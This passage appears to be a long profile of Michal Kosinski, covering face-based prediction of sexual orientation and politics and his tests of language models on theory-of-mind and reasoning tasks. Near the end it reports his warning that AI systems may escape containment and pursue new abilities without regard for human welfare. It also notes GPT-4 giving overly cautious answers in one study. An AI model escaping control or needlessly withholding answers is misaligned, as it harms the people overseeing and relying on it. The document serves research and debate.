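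Wang and Kosinski applied the stronger model to five photographs each of 1,000 men, 70 of whom were gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, so the model missed 23 gay men. Nine of the top ten were gay. With a single photograph of each man, the top 100 would include only about 30 gay men, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. A government that arrested everyone in the top 100 would arrest more straight men than gay men, but the technology would still be dangerous to both.

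### Face shape or grooming?

Gay rights groups condemned the paper at once. Ashland Johnson of the Human Rights Campaign called it "junk science" and said it put millions of people at risk, since a brutal regime could use it to identify those it believed to be gay. Others compared it to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face. The comparison persisted partly because Wang and Kosinski, besides predicting sexual orientation, argued that gay people tended to have faces less typical of their sex. They took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation.

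In a 2018 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell of Google and the psychologist Alexander Todorov offered a more ordinary explanation. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed, on average, in how often they wore make-up, glasses and beards. A few such yes-or-no questions separated lesbian from straight women nearly as well as the network had with one photograph. They also suggested that camera angle could partly explain apparent differences in bone structure, since straight men tended to photograph themselves from below, which makes the jaw look larger, while straight women tended to hold the camera higher.

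The sample made this problem worse, because people choose dating photographs to attract a particular kind of partner, so those pictures may carry more signals of orientation than passport photographs would. Everyone in the sample was also white and open about their sexuality on a dating site. Wang and Kosinski had tested the model on gay men's Facebook pictures, and it distinguished them from straight men's dating-site pictures 74% of the time. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on dating photographs, though people choose their Facebook pictures too.

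John Leuner, a student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the study in 2019 with 20,910 photographs from other dating sites. His network scored 68% for men and 77% for women, worse than the original for men and better for women. He then blurred the pictures until little remained but patches of colour and brightness, and a model still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Head angle was not related to orientation in his data, which counts against one part of the Google explanation.

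Photographs that people post online therefore do reveal something about their sexual orientation. For a gay man in a hostile country, it hardly matters whether a classifier identifies him by his jaw or his choice of glasses. The claim about hormones is much weaker, and the study was not a good test of it. A good test would need photographs in which nobody could choose their pose, expression or grooming.

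### Politics, with and without grooming

Kosinski later tested whether facial recognition could predict political orientation, beginning with a 2021 study in *Scientific Reports*. It used ordinary profile pictures of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site in the United States, Britain and Canada. Given one liberal and one conservative, the algorithm correctly told them apart 72% of the time, compared with 55% for people and 66% for a 100-item personality questionnaire. Part of the algorithm's accuracy came from demographics, since white people, older people and men are more often conservative. When the two people had the same age, sex and ethnicity, accuracy was still 69%.

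The earlier objection applied here too. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly, for instance, and head angle alone predicted political orientation with 58% accuracy. To control for such differences, Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people in a laboratory for a study published in *American Psychologist* in 2024. The participants wore black T-shirts, removed their jewellery and make-up, pulled back their hair and looked straight at the camera without expression. They also filled in a questionnaire on their politics.

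The algorithm's predictions correlated with those answers at 0.22 after the researchers removed the effects of age, sex and ethnicity. Human raters did about equally well, at 0.21. The researchers compared this accuracy with how well job interviews predict success at work. A correlation of 0.22 means that the face accounted for about 5% of the variation in political views. If the algorithm had to choose between someone on the left half of the scale and someone on the right, it would be correct about 60% of the time.

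Some of the signal therefore remains without grooming or pose, contrary to a strict version of the objection. But 60% is much closer to chance than 69%, and although the studies differ in other ways, the gap suggests that much of the accuracy with profile pictures came from self-presentation. The remaining signal isn't necessarily innate either. Conservatives in the study tended to have larger lower faces, and weight, which varies with diet and income, also changes the shape of a face. The result doesn't show what produces the signal for sexual orientation, where the possible causes are different.

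### Kosinski's case that privacy is lost

Kosinski defends all this work as a warning about things that companies and governments already do. "I'm not trying to improve the bomb," he told John Morgan (2018), in *Michal Kosinski: enemy of privacy or just a whistleblower?*, a profile for *Times Higher Education*. He said he was setting one off in his laboratory to show how much damage it could do. He had held back the paper on sexual orientation for a year, worried about hatred and his job, and then decided that keeping the knowledge from people would be inexcusable. After the paper appeared, he received death threats, and a campus police officer stood outside his door.

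Kosinski goes further than most privacy campaigners because he thinks privacy is already lost. He argues that no law can prevent what he calls a coming hurricane, because people leave too many traces and the methods for analyzing them are too cheap. He thinks society should prepare to live without privacy. He considers Cambridge Analytica a minor threat, run by novices foolish enough to boast about their methods, and worries more about governments and large companies. He also wants universities to relax their data-collection rules so that academics can discover what companies are doing in private.

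Kosinski's defence is strongest against the charge that he gave powerful organisations new capabilities, because Facebook and the intelligence agencies didn't need his small research group to learn what their data contained. It is weaker for smaller organisations, including SCL at the time, that can't afford their own research but can read his. He concedes that his warnings may give "some bad guys some bad ideas".

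His fatalism is less convincing. Within weeks of the 2013 paper on Likes, Facebook made Likes private by default, and from 2015 it stopped apps from collecting data on users' friends as Kogan's had. Neither change recovered the data people had already given away, but the second would have prevented the collection of most of the data SCL bought.

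## Testing language models and speaking about AI

Kosinski spent most of his career using algorithms to study people, but by 2021 he had begun giving psychological tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Explaining the change in an interview with Dolan (2025), *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, he said he had at first overlooked that an algorithm which predicts behaviour must also model the psychology behind it. What people write depends on their reasoning, personality and emotions, so a system that predicts their next word has to model those too. He therefore calls language models "models of the human mind".

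The argument is plausible but incomplete, because a system can predict what a process produces without working the same way. Sailors, for example, had usable tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides.

Two studies with Xubo Cao, also at Stanford, connect Kosinski's earlier research on personality to his work on language models. In *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* (2024), Cao and Kosinski used the numbers with which GPT-3 represents the names of 226 public figures to predict how 600 people rated the figures' personalities. The predictions correlated with the people's ratings at 0.78 to 0.88. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (2024), they asked ChatGPT-4 for ratings, which correlated with human ratings at 0.76 to 0.87. Both studies measured the public figures' reputations rather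 than their actual personalities.

### A false-belief task, step by step

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know, including their false beliefs. Children usually develop it at about four or five. Psychologists often test for it with a false-belief task, which checks whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. In one classic version, a child sees that a sweet box contains pencils and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside would expect to find.

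In his main paper on AI, Kosinski gives such tasks to language models. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), but he had posted it in February 2023 under a bolder title, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote new ones.

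In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of something, and the correct answer is "popcorn". In the second, before opening it, she calls a friend to say she has found a bag full of something, and the correct answer is "chocolate".

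A model could get this right without tracking Sam's beliefs, for instance by always repeating the label. So Kosinski added three control stories in which Sam's belief is true.

| Story | What Sam knows | Correct answer for her belief | How often GPT-4 gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | She has only read the wrong label | Chocolate | 100% |
| Open container | She has looked inside | Popcorn | 88.5% |
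| Correct label | The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | 99.7% |
| Informed protagonist | Her cousin has told her what is inside, and she believes it | Popcorn | 99.6% |

These percentages come from 1,000 completions of each sentence. Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, which made eight stories and 16 sentences. For the final scores, he used the setting that makes a model's answers least random, and a model solved the task only if it completed all 16 sentences correctly. Under this rule, a model that completed 95% of sentences correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would solve only 44% of tasks.

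### The scores

Half of the 40 tasks were about misleading containers like Sam's. In the other half, someone moves an object while its owner is away. For example, John leaves a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is gone. Kosinski gave all 40 tasks to eleven models.

| Model | Date | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models | 2018 to 2020 | 0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | January 2022 | 5% |
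| GPT-3 davinci-003, also called GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 20% |
| ChatGPT-4 | June 2023 | 75% |

ChatGPT-4 solved 90% of the container tasks but only 60% of the moved-object tasks. Its overall score matched the average for six-year-olds in a review of 178 earlier studies. The comparison is loose because those children heard different stories and researchers rarely score children as strictly as the model was scored.

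The scores had been much higher in the March 2023 version of the paper, at 90% for davinci-003 and 95% for GPT-4. Kosinski then revised the stories at the request of the journal's reviewers, which cut davinci-003's score to 60%. The true-belief controls cut it further, to 20%. GPT-4's score fell only to 75%. In February 2024 he replaced the original title with the neutral one.

Kosinski's conclusion is narrower than the first title suggested. He thinks models probably solved some tasks by recalling similar stories and others by chance or by exploiting patterns in the wording. He also thinks they may have solved some by tracking what the characters believed, and that this ability could have emerged as a by-product of learning language. The abstract of the journal version refers only to a "ToM-like ability".

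He leaves open whether a model that tracks beliefs really has a theory of mind. The philosopher John Searle argued that a person who answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer doesn't understand language either. Kosinski replies that a single brain cell doesn't understand anything, yet a brain does. If engineers built a perfect copy of a brain from simple parts, he would say it understands, so he concludes that understanding must appear somewhere between one part and the full copy. He leaves readers to decide whether today's models have reached that point. Popular accounts are often less careful, and a book excerpt in Fortune (2026) describes the paper as documenting that GPT-4 had theory of mind.

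### Ullman's objection

Within weeks, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied to the preprint with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 on eight small alterations to two of Kosinski's stories. When the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" was transparent, the model still put a 95% probability on Sam believing it held chocolate. The probability was 97% when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the cat story, the model predicted that Mark, who had moved the cat to the box, would think it was in the basket.

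Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers rather than learned to multiply. GPT-3.5 was also fragile. Ullman first reported an additional error about the transparent bag, but corrected this after finding that the error depended on an accidental double space in his prompt.

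Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures can't show how often a model succeeds. But some of Kosinski's own controls were very close to Ullman's variations. In one, a cousin tells Sam what is in the bag, much as the friend does in Ullman's version. When Kosinski applied the controls to all 40 tasks, GPT-3.5 failed most of them, so Ullman was right that its early score was misleading. GPT-4 passed most of the same controls, which Ullman's examples don't explain.

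The final tests did not include transparent containers. Kosinski argued that a model might fail such a story because it doesn't understand transparency, just as a poor child might fail an intelligence test question because it uses the word "regatta". Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found some support for this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They changed the story a little at a time and concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such implications removes many of the errors. This is only a partial defense of the models, though, because knowing that people learn things by seeing them is itself a basic part of theory of mind.

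In a letter to the journal, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggested that developers had probably trained or engineered newer models to solve these tasks, which would explain the sudden jump in scores. They gave no direct evidence, but outsiders can't rule this out while OpenAI reveals so little about its training. This possibility is a serious problem for the idea that the ability emerged by itself.

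Ullman also made a more basic argument, which better scores wouldn't refute. People judge minds partly by what produces the behaviour. For example, nobody feels rude for ignoring a recorded message that says "have a nice day". A false-belief task could therefore be a valid test for children but provide little evidence about a machine. Kosinski sides with Alan Turing, who thought the difference between thinking and behaving as if one thinks mattered little in practice. That view seems right for predicting how AI will affect people, but not for deciding whether an AI system has a mind.

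### Newer models

Later studies have gone beyond the 2023 scores with harder tests, and some of the best results still come from GPT-4. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognizing false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did poorly at spotting social blunders, apparently because its answers were overly cautious and noncommittal. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, published in January 2026, found that GPT-4 matched adults on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, extended through several more layers.

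Strategic games are a better check on memorization, because the player has to respond to an opponent's moves. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chooses each day whether to work or shirk, against a computer that chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. GPT-4.1 did so only when the researchers told it to predict the opponent's move before choosing. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of differing sophistication better than people did. The researchers collected this data between August and October 2025, so even these results don't cover the newest models.

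Models can still miss a small change in wording that matters a great deal to people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to rate the morality of various acts. People condemned a man who cut off an elder's beard to shame him, rating the act −2.94 on average. When the researchers changed "shame" to "shave", the human rating rose to 0.48, but that of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. This counts against the broad claim that language models are models of the human mind, even if they are good at inferring beliefs.

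Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, call the evidence mixed and note that researchers still disagree despite the growing number of tests. Kosinski was right to expect rapid progress. The best models can now do much of what people use theory of mind for, though it is much less clear how they do it.

### Intuitive mistakes

Kosinski's other major study of language models tested whether they make the same reasoning mistakes as people. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave ten OpenAI models 200 trick questions and compared their answers with those of 455 people. Of the questions, 150 were short mathematical puzzles known as cognitive reflection tests. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question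 is when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, though 30 is tempting, because the colony doubles on the last day.

The remaining 50 questions each contained a hidden mistake. The best-known question of this type is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two" without noticing that the question should name Noah.

The smallest models mostly gave confused answers. As models grew, they processed the puzzles well enough to give the wrong answers the puzzles were designed to prompt, and the best model before ChatGPT did so more often than people. ChatGPT mostly avoided these errors.

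| Who answered the mathematical puzzles | Correct | Fell for the trap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The questions with hidden mistakes showed a similar pattern. Davinci-003 answered 18% correctly, ChatGPT-3.5 74% and ChatGPT-4 88%.

Hagendorff and colleagues explain the pattern with psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A language model produces each word quickly and automatically, but it can use the words it has already written as a notepad. ChatGPT usually worked through a puzzle in writing, while older models just gave an answer. When the researchers told davinci-003 to use algebra, its share of correct answers rose from 5% to 28%.

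But written reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when the researchers told it to give only a short answer. They suggest that the newer models had something like a trained intuition from exposure to similar problems. Davinci-003 could acquire one from two solved examples, which raised its accuracy on one type of puzzle from 2% to 92%. This also suggests that ChatGPT may have scored well because it had seen many such puzzles and learned the trick to each type, rather than a general habit of checking its answers.

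Kosinski also worked on a study of AI agents with Tim Davidson, Veniamin Veselovsky, Robert West and others. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) uses bargaining between models to test how well they can pursue a goal through conversation. Searches found no AI papers by Kosinski from 2025 or 2026, although some may exist.

### Kosinski's public views on AI

Kosinski goes further in interviews than in his papers. In April 2023, he said in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (Gilson, 2023) that ChatGPT was very good at role-playing, telling stories and writing code, though he did not claim it was conscious or had goals. He rejected the idea that language models merely parrot their training data. He said a brain also consists of simple parts and asked, "If a human brain can do it, why shouldn't a silicon brain do it?"

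By January 2025 he was making bolder claims. He said in an interview at the DLD technology conference in Munich that he was convinced general artificial intelligence already existed. He also saw no reason why models could not soon simulate consciousness or "even develop something like consciousness". The interview was later broadcast in the Danish Techtopia podcast episode *Har vi allerede bevidst AI?*. That month he told Dolan that consciousness was unlikely to be the most that neural networks could achieve, and that AI might develop abilities people can't begin to understand. His experiments don't test any of these predictions, because a model can pass a false-belief task whether or not it is conscious.

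He has also answered critics who say that language models only recognize patterns, telling Dolan that human intelligence could be described as "just" pattern recognition too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that recognizing patterns can't amount to intelligence. But patterns differ in how well they apply to new situations, which is what Ullman was testing.

The risk he describes most concretely is persuasion. He told Techtopia that Cambridge Analytica had perhaps a few hundred messages for all the voters it profiled, whereas a chatbot can hold a different conversation with every voter, judge their traits from what they write and adjust its arguments. He thinks the same skill could make chatbots excellent tutors and therapists. The concern follows from his work on psychological targeting, but his advertising experiments measured clicks and purchases, not conversations or votes.

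In March 2023 he warned on Twitter that people might not be able to contain AI systems for much longer. He told Gilson that the danger was indifference rather than malice. He said AI might keep developing new abilities and use them without regard for human welfare, because "it doesn't particularly care about us at all."

Kosinski's suggestions are mostly for researchers. He wants psychologists to study AI systems as they study people, since engineers can't deduce what a large network will do from its design. He argues that psychology is especially well placed to detect new abilities in these systems and help society prepare for them. The proposal is sensible, and his own tests show both its value and how easily a poorly controlled test can mislead.

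Kosinski doesn't appear to have published a developed position on AI governance. In his interviews he asks how people could control systems more capable than themselves, but doesn't say whether governments should license such systems, require tests before release or slow their development. The laws he calls for are meant to keep people safe once privacy is gone.

He is also paid to speak about AI, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject. APB Speakers lists Google, McKinsey and PwC among his past audiences and says he sits on the AI board of TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company. He has also advised government agencies, and his website lists testimony to the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Department of Justice and the European Parliament, but doesn't include what he told them. APB Speakers credits him with being among the first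 to show theory of mind emerging in language models, a stronger claim than he makes in the paper. He published the tasks and code for his tests, so anyone can rerun them instead of taking his results on trust.
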